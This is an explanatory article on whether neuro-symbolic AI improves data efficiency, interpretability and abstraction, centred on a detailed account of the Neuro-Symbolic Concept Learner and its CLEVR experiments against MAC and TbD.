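# Does adding symbolic components to neural networks improve data efficiency, interpretability and abstraction?

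## The three claims and what would count as evidence

Neuro-symbolic AI combines two older traditions of artificial intelligence: neural networks, which learn from examples, and symbolic systems, which reason with knowledge written down as symbols and rules. *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (Lappin, 2025) recounts that Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, suggested a hybrid in 1991, with networks for perception and symbols for reasoning. Today's advocates claim that such hybrids need fewer training examples than a neural network on its own (data efficiency), that people can follow their reasoning (interpretability), and that they can apply what they have learned to new combinations, larger scenes and new tasks (abstraction). These three claims are separate, since a system could learn from few examples and still reason in a way that people can't follow.

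### Networks, symbols and programs

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results, and passes on a value that depends on the sum. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights until particular inputs produce the desired outputs. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out that this basic idea has not changed since the beginning, while networks have grown to as many as trillions of weights and their architectures and training methods have improved. An end-to-end network goes from input to answer with no hand-specified symbolic step in between.

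A symbol is a discrete token, such as RED or LEFT-OF, that stands for something. A program is a sequence or tree of operations on symbols. "Take all the objects, keep the red ones, count them" is a three-step program, and it runs the same way whatever the objects are. To run on a picture, the program needs grounding, which is a link between the symbol RED and the red things in the picture. Neural networks can learn that link from examples.

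Neuro-symbolic systems therefore usually split the work in two, as *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) describes. A network turns the raw input into symbols, and a program computes the answer from them. The designers normally write a small set of permitted operations in advance, called a domain-specific language (DSL). If the question is in English, a semantic parser translates it into a program in the DSL, and an executor runs the program on a description of the scene. This description is often object-based, meaning that it lists the objects, each with a feature vector (a row of numbers that summarises how the object looks). The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) has all of these parts. Its "concepts" are named properties and relations, such as red, cube or left of.

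### CLEVR, a world of simple objects

In visual question answering, a system answers ordinary-language questions about images. Much of the evidence about neuro-symbolic systems comes from one dataset for this task, *CLEVR* (Johnson, Li and colleagues, 2016). The dataset is named after Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its human observers. Question-answering systems can also rely on unintended cues. A network may answer "What covers the ground?" correctly only because people tend to ask this question about pictures of snow.

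CLEVR removes most of those cues by generating its images and questions artificially. Its 100,000 images are computer renderings of three to ten objects. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, large or small, metal or rubber, in one of eight colours, and can be left of, right of, in front of or behind another. Nearly a million questions come from 90 templates, and more than 853,000 of them are unique. The generator also balances the answers, so a network given only the question gets about 12.5% on questions about the eight colours, which is chance level.

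Every question comes with a program that computes its answer from the true description of the scene. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" has seven steps, each working on the result of the previous one. `scene` returns all the objects, `filter_shape` keeps the cylinders, and `unique` checks that there is exactly one. `relate` then finds everything behind that cylinder, a second `filter_shape` keeps the cubes, a second `unique` checks that there is exactly one, and `query_color` returns its colour.

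Johnson and colleagues warned against treating a high score on CLEVR as the goal, since a hand-crafted system with explicit knowledge of the CLEVR world might do well and still fail to generalise to real settings. Their warning is relevant to any system whose DSL contains operations such as *filter* and *query*, because the CLEVR questions were generated using operations of this kind.

### The argument for data efficiency

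Learning from examples works partly by elimination. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses about how inputs relate to answers, and each example rules out the ones that disagree with it. If the designers supply a correct rule, they shrink the set before the learner sees any examples.

For a finite set there is an exact statement, which UW-Madison's *Learning Theory Part 1*, a set of lecture slides, credits to Blumer and colleagues (1987):

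$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples, $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses in the set $H$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The highest acceptable error rate on new examples is $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that an unlucky training sample misleads the learner. With this many examples, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that every hypothesis in $H$ that fits them all has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$.

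The proof starts with a bad hypothesis, one with an error rate above $\varepsilon$. It gets a single random example right with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and $m$ in a row with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them gets all $m$ examples right is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be no larger than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

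CLEVR illustrates how a supplied rule can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Its 3 shapes, 2 sizes, 2 materials and 8 colours make 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object, but only 3 + 2 + 2 + 8 = 15 concepts. Suppose a learner has to work out which kinds of object an unfamiliar word picks out, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.05 and $\delta$ = 0.01. If the word could mean any subset of the 96 kinds, there are $2^{96}$ hypotheses, and the bound is 1,423 examples. Now suppose the designer specifies that, for each attribute, a word either fixes one value or leaves it open, as "red" and "large metal cube" do. That leaves (3+1) × (2+1) × (2+1) × (8+1) = 324 hypotheses, and 208 examples are enough. The number of examples falls only about sevenfold, although the number of hypotheses falls by a factor of more than $10^{26}$, because the bound depends on $|H|$ only through its logarithm.

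The same factoring explains why 15 concepts should take fewer examples to learn than 96 kinds. A red sphere and a red cube are both examples of red, so a learner that treats colour separately from shape can use each object to learn about both its colour and its shape.

The argument holds only under two conditions. First, the right hypothesis has to be in $H$. A word that means "red cube or blue sphere" is not among the 324, so no amount of data will lead the learner to it. Second, the training and test examples have to come from the same distribution, as IISc's *Lecture-06* states alongside the same theorem. Even then, the number deserves little trust outside toy cases. UW-Madison cautions that most such analyses concern the worst case and that the bounds are generally not tight, and for infinite sets of hypotheses a different measure of size has to replace $|H|$. The bound therefore supports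 the direction of the claim, but experiments have to measure how much data a real system saves.

### The arguments for interpretability and abstraction

The steps between question and answer have names in a neuro-symbolic system, whereas in an end-to-end network they are long lists of unnamed numbers. If the executor returns "brown" for a grey cube, a person can check the program to see whether the parser parsed the question incorrectly, then check the intermediate results to see whether the network classified a sphere as a cylinder or got the colour wrong. The person can also correct the faulty symbol and run the program again.

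Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, accept this argument under two conditions. The symbolic reasoning must have bounded complexity, since a trace too long to read explains little, and the symbols must mean the same thing in the network and the program. Even then, although the trace is faithful to the symbolic computation, it doesn't explain how the network came to classify something as a cylinder.

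The argument for abstraction is that a system can combine concepts it already knows to handle something new, which is called compositional generalisation. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to put the orange cylinder to the left of the bottle. A system that has learned "orange", "cylinder", "bottle" and "left" separately can assemble the meaning from those parts, even if it has never encountered the instruction before. A similar argument applies to larger scenes, because an operation that picks out the orange things from a set works on three objects or on thirty. It also applies to new tasks, since a concept learned from answering questions could be used to search for images or direct a robot.

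In cognitive science, the argument goes back at least to the 1980s, when Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", that symbolic models have this property by construction, and that the neural networks of the time did not. A symbolic executor recombines its operations perfectly because someone built it to, but its concepts come from a neural network, and a network trained on grey cubes may not recognise a red one.

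### How strongly people hold these views

Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu list data efficiency, compositional generalisation, continual learning and transfer to new tasks without further training, and write that these advantages "have been demonstrated across applications in vision, language, and robotics". They briefly mention interpretability as one of several further benefits, and acknowledge as a limitation that many of these systems rely on a predefined domain-specific language. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, go further and call neuro-symbolic approaches "the most promising path" to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

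The paper by Marra and colleagues presents these claims quite differently, although its authors work in the same field. It came out in November 2026, following discussions at a workshop supported the month before by CNRS, the French national research centre. Marra and colleagues call the idea that encoded knowledge allows smaller models, less training data and better generalisation "one research hypothesis", and treat generalisation beyond the training distribution as another. They cite encouraging results in structured settings, such as systems that learned to add short numbers and then added longer ones, or that moved from fewer to more disks in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But they ask researchers to test when structure helps, and they warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a system worse. Their caution counts for more than an outsider's would because they have good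 reason to like the approach.

Lappin, a computational linguist, is more sceptical and distinguishes two designs. He finds that building symbolic structure into the network itself, such as by adding grammatical trees to a language model, mostly yields gains of one or two percentage points, which tend to shrink as the plain network gets more data. He finds the results more hopeful when the network and the symbolic part remain separate and are connected by an interface, though he calls that conclusion a conjecture. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner is closer to the second design.

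In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case against building knowledge into AI systems. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in what they knew about the domain, and this worked for a while, but then it was overtaken by general methods, namely search and learning, that could use far more computation. Sutton wants researchers to stop building in simple ways of thinking about space and objects, among other things, which would include object-based representations.

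Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term". A neuro-symbolic system that beats an end-to-end network on a small training set is therefore not evidence against him. The dispute is over whether the lead lasts once the network has plenty of data and computation, and whether plenty of data will ever be available. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu expect that it often will not be in robotics, because labelled examples of physical action are expensive and sometimes infeasible to collect.

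Developments since 2019 have supported Sutton more on abstraction than on data efficiency. Griffiths and colleagues argue that large networks now show much of the compositionality that people once took as a sign of symbols, and that the remaining gap with humans is smaller than ever. They also concede that language models learn from trillions of words, whereas a person needs perhaps 10 to 100 million, and that models trained on a human-sized amount of text are much less impressive.

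### Four tests of a fair comparison

A neuro-symbolic system usually differs from the baseline in more than one way, so a higher score alone does not show that the symbolic part produced the gain. Four tests help to isolate the symbolic part's effect.

*Equal prior knowledge.* Prior knowledge is whatever the designers supply in advance, such as rules, operations, labels and pretrained parts. It is hard to compare because it comes in different forms. In the 2019 comparison by Mao and colleagues, two rival systems trained on 700,000 program labels. The Concept Learner used no program labels, but it had a hand-written domain-specific language and an object detector pretrained on 4,000 CLEVR images with a box marked around each object.

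Some advocates reject this test. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper on neural networks and hard constraints, compare a system that received the rules of Sudoku with a network that had to infer them. They answer the objection that the two faced different learning problems by calling the mismatch the "mechanism of action", since the aim is to turn a reasoning task into a perception task. This is sound advice for an engineer who already has the rules, but it does not show that a symbolic executor is the best way to use them. A designer could also give the rules to an end-to-end network, by generating extra training examples from them or by penalising answers that break them. A fair comparison includes such a network.

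*Equal input representation.* Counting red things is nearly trivial for a system that starts with a list of objects, but much harder for one that starts with a grid of image features and must first locate the objects. Most systems competing with the Concept Learner in 2019 used such grids. If only one system in a comparison receives the list, its entire gain may come from the list rather than the program. A fair comparison gives both systems either the same list or the true scene description, which Johnson and colleagues call "perfect sight".

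*Test data outside the training distribution.* The images in an ordinary CLEVR test set come from the same generator as the training images, so a high score is relevant to data efficiency but reveals little about abstraction. Johnson and colleagues therefore made a harder version. In training, cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes swapped palettes, while spheres came in every colour throughout. Their best network's accuracy fell from 85% to 51% on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders. It did about as well as before on spheres, which shows that it had learned the colours but tied them to shapes. A system that treats colour and shape as separate concepts should pass this test, but its designers have built in the independence that the test measures, so a fair comparison again requires equal prior knowledge.

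A system can answer many CLEVR questions correctly for the wrong reason, so its concepts need checking as well as its answers. If both cubes in a scene are brown, for example, it can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. CLEVR records the true properties of every object, so researchers can compare a system's concepts with them directly. Mao and colleagues did this for the Concept Learner in 2019 and found about 99% accuracy on object properties.

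Stein and colleagues had less reassuring results when they compared Scallop, a framework that trains a network together with a hand-written program, with a large pretrained model that was prompted but not trained further. Among the CLEVR questions that Scallop got right and the pretrained model got wrong, Scallop had identified the true symbols in only 14%. These selected cases do not measure Scallop's overall accuracy, but they are the ones in which it appeared to be the better system. In one, it labelled a large blue sphere as small but still answered correctly because the program never used that sphere. Researchers use the term "reasoning shortcut" when wrong meanings systematically yield right answers. Accuracy on the training task cannot reveal such a shortcut.

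## How the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner works

Mao and colleagues presented the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner at the International Conference on Learning Representations in May 2019. It learns from images paired with questions and answers, without labels for the objects' colours or shapes and without the correct program for each question. This makes learning harder because the two learned parts depend on each other. When an answer is wrong, the perception network may have confused a cube with a cylinder, or the semantic parser may have produced the wrong program, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone. Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, had avoided this problem by training an earlier system on labelled object properties and 270 annotated programs. Much of the Concept Learner's design compensates for the lack of such labels and programs.

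### From the image to concept scores

A pretrained Mask R-CNN, an object-detection network, first draws a box around each object. A second network, ResNet-34, turns the contents of each box into a feature vector. Mao and colleagues append features of the whole image to this vector, because an object is large or small only compared with others. The result is a list of unnamed objects, each with a vector.

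The system then scores every object against every concept. Each attribute (colour, shape, material and size) has its own operator, a learned function that maps an object's vector into a space reserved for that attribute. Each concept is a learned vector too. To decide whether an object is red, the system maps the object into the colour space and measures how closely it lines up with the vector for red:

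$$\Pr[\text{object } i \text{ is red}] = \sigma\left(\frac{\langle u^{\text{color}}(o_i),\, v^{\text{red}}\rangle - \gamma}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $o_i$ is the feature vector of object $i$, $u^{\text{color}}$ is the colour operator, and $v^{\text{red}}$ is the concept vector for red. The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The constant $\gamma$ shifts the similarity and $\tau$ scales it. The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ converts the result into a probability.

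The scaling allows the system to assign probabilities close to 0 or 1. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1, so without scaling, the sigmoid would only give probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73. With $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\tau = 0.1$, values invented for illustration, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95, a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.5, and a similarity of −0.1 gives 0.05.

The full formula computes the fraction in every attribute's space and takes a weighted sum of the results. The weights indicate which attribute the concept belongs to. If "red" has all its weight on colour, only the colour term remains. For a relation such as "left of", the system joins the vectors of two objects and scores the pair in a similar way. For "same colour", it can compare the two objects directly in the colour space, without a concept vector.

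### From the question to a program

Before the parser processes a question, hand-written rules pick out the concept words and sort them by type. In Mao and colleagues' example, "What is the color of the cube right of the red matte object?", the rules classify "color" as an attribute, "right" as a relation, and "cube" as an object concept. They also merge "red matte object" into a single object concept.

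The parser receives only the type of each concept word, so its input is the same for "What is the size of the sphere left of the blue metal object?" The parser can therefore handle concept words that never occurred in training. The rules also do a good part of the language processing, because once they have replaced the concept words with their types, a CLEVR question is close to the template that generated it.

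The parser consists mainly of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. An encoder turns the question into a vector, and a decoder builds the program from the outermost operation inwards. For the question about the cube, the decoder should choose Query with "color", then Filter with "cube", Relate with "right", Filter with "red matte object", and finally Scene, which takes no input and so ends the program:

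`Query(Color, Filter(Cube, Relate(Right, Filter(Red Matte Object, Scene))))`

When an operation needs a concept, the decoder must choose from the concepts that the rules found in the question. This restriction greatly reduces the number of possible programs. For example, a question that never mentions green can't produce a program about green things.

### Running the program on probabilities

An ordinary program works with definite sets, in which an object is either red or not. That is a problem for training, because a neural network learns through small adjustments. Raising an object's red score from 0.60 to 0.61 would leave the answer unchanged, so there would be no sign that the adjustment was a good one. The Concept Learner's executor instead represents a set as a list of probabilities, one for each object in the scene. Every operation in the DSL has a soft version that computes with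 these probabilities. The main ones are:

| Operation | Purpose | Soft version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keep the objects that fit a concept | For each object, take the minimum of its probability of being in the set and its concept score |
| Relate | Find the objects that stand in a relation to a given object | For each object, add up its relation scores with all possible reference objects, each multiplied by the probability that it is the right one |
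| Query | Return an object's colour, shape, material or size | Average the objects' scores for each possible value, weighted by the probability that each object is the right one |
| Count | Return the number of objects in a set | Add up the probabilities |
| Exist | Check whether a set contains anything | Take the maximum probability |

Consider an invented scene with a red cube, a red sphere and a blue cube, and the question "How many red cubes are there?" Suppose the perception network gives these scores:

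| Object | Red | Cube | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Red sphere | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Blue cube | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Scene starts every object at 1. Filtering by red takes the minimum of 1 and each object's red score, which leaves 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05. Filtering by cube takes the minimum of each of these numbers and the object's cube score, which leaves 0.95, 0.10 and 0.05. Count adds these up to 1.10, which the system reads as 1. If the question were "Is there a red cube?", the program would end with Exist, which returns the highest score, 0.95, so the answer would be yes.

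The question "What size is the red cube?" takes one more step, because Query works on a single object and Filter returns a set. The executor calculates each object's odds, $p/(1-p)$, and divides them by their total. The odds here are 19, 0.11 and 0.05, so the red cube receives 99.1% of the weight, and its size almost entirely determines the answer.

Soft counting can overcount in larger scenes because small scores add up. If ten objects each score 0.06 for being a red cube, the count is 0.6, which is closer to 1 than to 0, although none of them is likely to be a red cube. Exist avoids this problem because it takes the maximum score, which is still 0.06. Mao and colleagues note that the executor can switch to definite yes-or-no values after training, as in the system by Yi and colleagues. With a cut-off at 0.5, the count would then be zero.

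### Learning from answers alone

Training adjusts the perception network and the parser to make correct answers as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\Theta_v,\,\Theta_s}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\Pr\big[A = \text{Executor}(\text{Perception}(S;\Theta_v),\,P)\big]\Big]$$

$S$ is the image, $A$ is the correct answer, and $P$ is a program the parser produces for the question. $\Theta_v$ and $\Theta_s$ are the adjustable weights of the perception network and the parser. $\mathbb{E}_P$ is an average over the programs the parser might produce, weighted by their probabilities. The executor has no weights, so it doesn't learn.

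Perception is trained like an ordinary neural network. Because the executor's operations are soft, the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in each concept score would affect the answer. It can then pass corrections back through the executor to the concept vectors, the attribute operators and ResNet-34.

Suppose the correct answer in the invented scene was 2. Training would then push the count up. Because Filter takes a minimum, the correction applies only to the lower of each object's two scores. It raises the supposed sphere's cube score, the supposed blue cube's red score and the first object's red score, which is already high. The sigmoid is steeper at 0.10 than at 0.05, so the supposed sphere's cube score gets nearly twice the push of the supposed blue cube's red score. Other questions and scenes are needed to tell whether the system misjudged a shape or a colour, because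 this answer fits either mistake.

The parser needs a different training method because programs are discrete, with no intermediate step between operations such as Filter and Relate. Mao and colleagues use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. The parser samples a program, the executor runs it, and the reward is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then makes the rewarded programs more probable. Learning is slow when correct programs are rare, since most samples receive a reward of 0.

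For complex questions, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner therefore replaces sampling with exhaustive search. It keeps the perception network fixed, runs every valid program for a question on the network's current classifications, and collects the programs that return the correct answer. The parser then trains on these programs as if they were labels.

### Programs that are right by luck

A program can give the correct answer without representing the question correctly. If a red object is to the left of both a sphere and a cube, a program that selects objects left of the sphere and one that selects objects left of the cube will both return it. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) call programs that are right by accident "spurious programs". In their task, a parser translates a series of instructions, such as telling a man in a yellow hat to move, into a program.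 On average, they found at least 1,600 programs per training example that produced the correct result, and almost all of them misrepresented the instructions. The Concept Learner rules out many spurious programs by allowing only concepts from the question, but it can still use the wrong object when a question mentions both a sphere and a cube.

To suppress the remaining spurious programs, Mao and colleagues weight each successful program by its current probability under the parser. If $\mathbb{Q}$ is the set of successful programs for a question, training minimises

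$$\ell = \sum_{p \in \mathbb{Q}} w_p \cdot (-\log \Pr[p]), \qquad w_p = \Pr[p],$$

and treats $w_p$ as a constant when it calculates the adjustments. The gradient of $\log \Pr[p]$ is the gradient of $\Pr[p]$ divided by $\Pr[p]$, so the weight cancels the denominator. Each step therefore raises the total probability of the successful programs. REINFORCE does the same on average, but with the noise that comes from sampling.

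The weighting works because a spurious program succeeds in only some scenes. Suppose the parser gives the correct program a probability of 0.2 and a spurious one 0.1, and the spurious one succeeds in 30% of scenes. Averaged over all scenes, the correct program gets a weight of 0.2 and the spurious one 0.03, so training favours the correct one.

This weighting can favor a spurious program that starts out much more probable than the correct one. If the spurious program had a probability of 0.5 and the correct one 0.01, their average weights would be 0.15 and 0.01, and training would at first strengthen the spurious program. Guu and colleagues tested this kind of weighting on their own task, and their parser got less than 1% of five-instruction sequences right in each of three domains. When they rescaled the weights so that every training example had the same total weight, accuracy rose to between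 33% and 49%.

The Concept Learner uses the weights without rescaling, yet its parser becomes almost perfect on CLEVR. This is probably because the training questions are ordered so that the parser is trained on short programs before the exhaustive search begins, and it therefore already assigns a higher probability to correct programs when the search starts.

### Lessons in order of difficulty

Mao and colleagues divide the training questions into a curriculum of three lessons. The first covers the properties of objects, with questions such as "What is the shape of the red object?" The second introduces relations, and the third uses the full range of CLEVR questions. The scenes also grow from three objects to ten during training. When scenes have few objects and programs are short, the model has fewer ways to reach a correct answer by mistake, so each answer provides more information about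 the concepts.

Training also freezes parts of the system so that it doesn't have to learn everything at once. While the system learns relations, the concept vectors and operators for object properties stay fixed. The third lesson starts with the whole perception network frozen, which gives the parser time to adapt to longer questions, and ends by training all the learned parts together.

Training failed when Mao and colleagues removed either part of the curriculum. Without a gradual increase in the number of objects, the perception network got stuck at about the accuracy of random guessing, even when trained only on questions from the first lesson. If the questions were not ordered by complexity, joint training of the perception network and the parser did not converge.

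A later experiment suggests that the second failure may have come from stopping training too early. Li, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Competence-aware Curriculum for Visual Concepts Learning via Question Answering*, built a system on the same design and trained it on questions in random order. After 700,000 training steps, it answered only 44.7% of questions correctly, compared with 95.9% for a version with hand-ordered lessons. But the random-order version did converge after about 1.2 million steps, compared with about 800,000 for the version with lessons. The two implementations differ in some details, so this does not prove that the original would have converged too, but it suggests that a curriculum can greatly shorten training without being strictly necessary.

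Li and colleagues also found a way to order the questions automatically. They borrowed item response theory, which educational researchers use to estimate the difficulty of test questions and the ability of test-takers. Their method estimates the difficulty $b_c$ of each concept and the system's current competence $\theta_c$ with it, and sets the probability of recognising the concept at $\sigma(\theta_c - b_c)$. Ignoring guesses, the probability of answering a question correctly is the product of these probabilities over all the concepts in it. Training skips questions that are currently too easy or too hard. The system converged after about 400,000 steps, half as many as with hand-ordered lessons.

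The method estimated that colours were the hardest concepts and spatial relations the easiest, although the hand-made curriculum teaches relations second. It treats concepts as independent, which is reasonable in CLEVR but not for real images, where labels such as "huge" and "large" overlap. In 2025, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu wrote that automatically designing curricula that adapt as human learners do was still an unsolved problem.

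### What the designers supplied

Mao and colleagues describe the system as learning from "natural supervision", meaning images with questions and answers. It does learn its concepts and its parsing without direct labels for either, but its designers supplied a good deal of other prior knowledge:

- They wrote the DSL and the executor. The DSL has 13 operations, and each has a counterpart among the functions that Johnson and colleagues used to generate the CLEVR questions. Filter, for example, combines their four separate functions for filtering by size, colour, material and shape.
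- They listed the concept words, assigned a type to each, and wrote the rules that extract and group them.
- They pretrained the object detector on the 4,000 images with marked boxes, which specify where the objects are, but not their colours or shapes.
- They started with a ResNet-34 that had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This contributed little. With random starting weights instead, accuracy on shapes fell from 98.7% to 97.5%, and the other properties hardly changed.
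- They chose the order of the lessons. To do so, they sorted the questions by the depth of their true programs, so they made some use of CLEVR's program annotations even though the parser did not train on them.
- They added a question template. In the original CLEVR questions, a Filter follows every Relate, as in "the cube left of the sphere". If there is only one cube, a system can find it without knowing what "left" means, and Mao and colleagues found that relations were harder to learn as a result. They added questions such as "What's the number of objects that are left of the cube?", which depend more directly on the relation.

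The DSL matters most for judging the system's capacity for abstraction. The system has to learn what red things look like and which program fits a question, but it does not have to learn how to count, compare or combine sets, because "how to execute program instructions based on the learned concepts is programmed", as Mao and colleagues write. Since the DSL mirrors the generator of the test questions, Johnson and colleagues' warning about high scores on CLEVR applies. The DSL also has to be extended by hand. When Mao and colleagues applied the system to scenes from the video game Minecraft, they had to add two operations, one to find the object that is, for example, closest to the camera, and one to check whether an object belongs to a set.

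Later researchers have removed some of these items, though usually by supplying something else. *Language-Mediated, Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2020) replaced the pretrained detector with a network that learns to divide an image into candidate objects by reconstructing it. Each candidate $k$ gets a score $s_k$ for how likely it is to be a single object, and Filter takes the minimum of this score and its usual output. Training can then use a wrong answer to correct how the system divides up the image. For example, the system may miscount frying pans if it treats a pan and its handle as two objects.

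On images of household objects, this feedback from language reduced the share of objects that the network split into pieces from 15.7% to about 10%. But Wang and colleagues used a pretrained semantic parser, whereas the original system learned to parse for itself. They also had to generate simpler images with clean backgrounds, because existing object-discovery methods could not handle the original ones.

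The need for objects is still a difficulty. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) describes it as a limit on where neuro-symbolic learning can be applied, because the object structure of an input is often not known in advance. The paper's method is designed to learn this structure from labels for whole images, but it needs a program that specifies how the objects' properties determine each label.

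Some methods avoid a fixed list of concept words. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu describe one that starts from a small set of universal grammar rules and creates a concept from a word's grammatical role, so that the adjective "orange" becomes a property of objects. Another uses a large language model to translate questions into programs and name new concepts as they come up. This removes the hand-written list but makes the system depend on a model trained on internet-scale text and code, which is far more prior knowledge than the list contained.

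## What the Concept Learner's experiments showed

In their main experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner on less than a tenth of CLEVR's training images, and it answered 98.9% of questions about new images correctly. Two strong competing models were far less accurate when trained on a tenth of the images, although all three were almost equally accurate when trained on the full set.

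### Learning from a tenth of the images

The experiments compared the Concept Learner with MAC and TbD. *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) introduced MAC, an end-to-end network that works through a question in a fixed number of steps, normally twelve. At each step it focuses on a few words of the question, looks for the relevant regions of the image, and updates a memory with what it finds. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) introduced TbD, which is itself a kind of hybrid. Like the Concept Learner, it translates the question into a program, but it runs the program with a set of small neural networks called modules. The And and Or modules are hand-written, and the rest learn their operations from examples.

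With 10% of the training images, the Concept Learner scored 98.9%, MAC 67.3% and TbD 54.2%. With all the images, they scored 99.2%, 98.9% and 99.1% respectively. A system that always gives the most common answer to each type of question scores 42.1%, so with 10% of the images MAC beat it by only 25.2 points and TbD by only 12.1.

The 10% refers to images, and the share of questions was larger. CLEVR has 70,000 training images and about 700,000 questions, or ten per image. Mao and colleagues report training the Concept Learner on 5,000 images, 7% of the total, but they generated 20 questions for each, which makes 100,000 questions, or 14% of the usual number. They don't state whether the competing models also had 20 questions per image. The Concept Learner's object detector had also been trained on 4,000 other images with marked boxes.

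MAC's accuracy seems to depend heavily on how many different images it is trained on. In Hudson and Manning's own test with 10% of the data, it scored 85.5%, 18 points higher than in the 2019 comparison. They drew 70,000 of the 700,000 questions at random, without limiting the number of images. Because each image has ten questions, their sample still covered about 65% of the images ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), or roughly 46,000. Measured against 85.5%, the Concept Learner's lead is 13 points instead of 32.

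Later comparisons support the smaller lead. *Grammar-Based Grounded Lexicon Learning* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test on a simplified CLEVR that left out about half of the original sentence templates. With 10% of the data, the Concept Learner scored 98.5%, MAC 85.4% and TbD 44.5%. In their 2025 review, Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu put the Concept Learner's lead over all baselines at 14%.

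Even the smaller lead represents a large saving in data. In Hudson and Manning's test, MAC reached 94.3% with 175,000 questions, 97.6% with 350,000, and 98.9% with the full 700,000. The Concept Learner reached 98.9% with 100,000 questions and a fourteenth of the images.

*PTR* (2021), a benchmark with questions about objects and their parts, similarly tests Yi and colleagues' neuro-symbolic system. The system performed well with 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training images. However, it also trained on annotated parts and programs, so this is not evidence that a neuro-symbolic system can learn efficiently from answers alone.

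### Where the gain comes from

Mao and colleagues credit the Concept Learner's ready-made executor, because its rivals, MAC and TbD, have to learn steps such as counting from examples. If this explanation is right, the rivals should lose the most accuracy on counting and comparison questions when training data is scarce. Mao and colleagues don't break down the 10% results by question type, so their results don't show whether this happens. With the full training set, counting was the weakest category for MAC (97.2%), TbD (97.6%) and the Concept Learner (98.2%), even though the Concept Learner's executor counts by simple addition. Its counting errors must therefore come mostly from perception, and some of the rivals' errors may too.

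TbD's low score shows that programs alone don't make a system data-efficient. In the 2022 test, its parser was almost perfect even with 10% of the data, so Mao, Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the modules. A TbD module has several layers of weights and must learn both what a concept looks like and how to apply it to a grid of image features. Once the Concept Learner has learned the attribute operators, it needs only one new vector per concept. MAC, which has no explicit programs, did better than TbD in both tests.

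The Concept Learner therefore differs from TbD in at least three ways: it has a fixed executor, a list of objects, and separate spaces for colour, shape, material and size. *What's Left?* (2023) provides some evidence about the separate spaces. Its program-based system, LEFT, does not assume that there are four attributes or that each concept belongs to exactly one of them. LEFT beat all the end-to-end networks at every training set size tested, but it did worse than the Concept Learner when trained on 10% of CLEVR. *What's Left?* attributes this gap to the Concept Learner's extra assumptions, and most of the overall gain in data efficiency to program-based reasoning.

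However, the design of an end-to-end network can matter about as much as adding symbolic components. MAC stores the part of the question it is processing separately from the information it has retrieved from the image. Hudson and Manning merged the two, a change that involved no symbolic components, and accuracy fell by 20 points on a 10% subset of CLEVR. That drop is larger than the Concept Learner's 13-point lead over MAC.

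### An attempt to give the rivals objects

Mao and colleagues recognised that the list of objects might explain their system's advantage, and they tried to control for it by building versions of MAC and TbD that received object features instead of a grid. The features came from the same kind of network that the Concept Learner uses, in a list of 12 places with zeros in any unused ones.

In a second pair of variants, the rival models kept the grid but also received a mask marking the parts of the image that contain objects. The mask suppressed attention to the background.

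| System | Visual input | 10% of images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Learner | Objects | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| MAC | Grid | 67.3% | 98.9% |
| MAC | Grid with mask | 68.4% | 98.7% |
| MAC | Objects | 51.2% | 79.5% |
| TbD | Grid | 54.2% | 99.1% |
| TbD | Grid with mask | 55.0% | 99.0% |
| TbD | Objects | 52.6% | 84.1% |

The masks sped up training but barely changed accuracy. The object features made both rivals much worse, even with the full training set.

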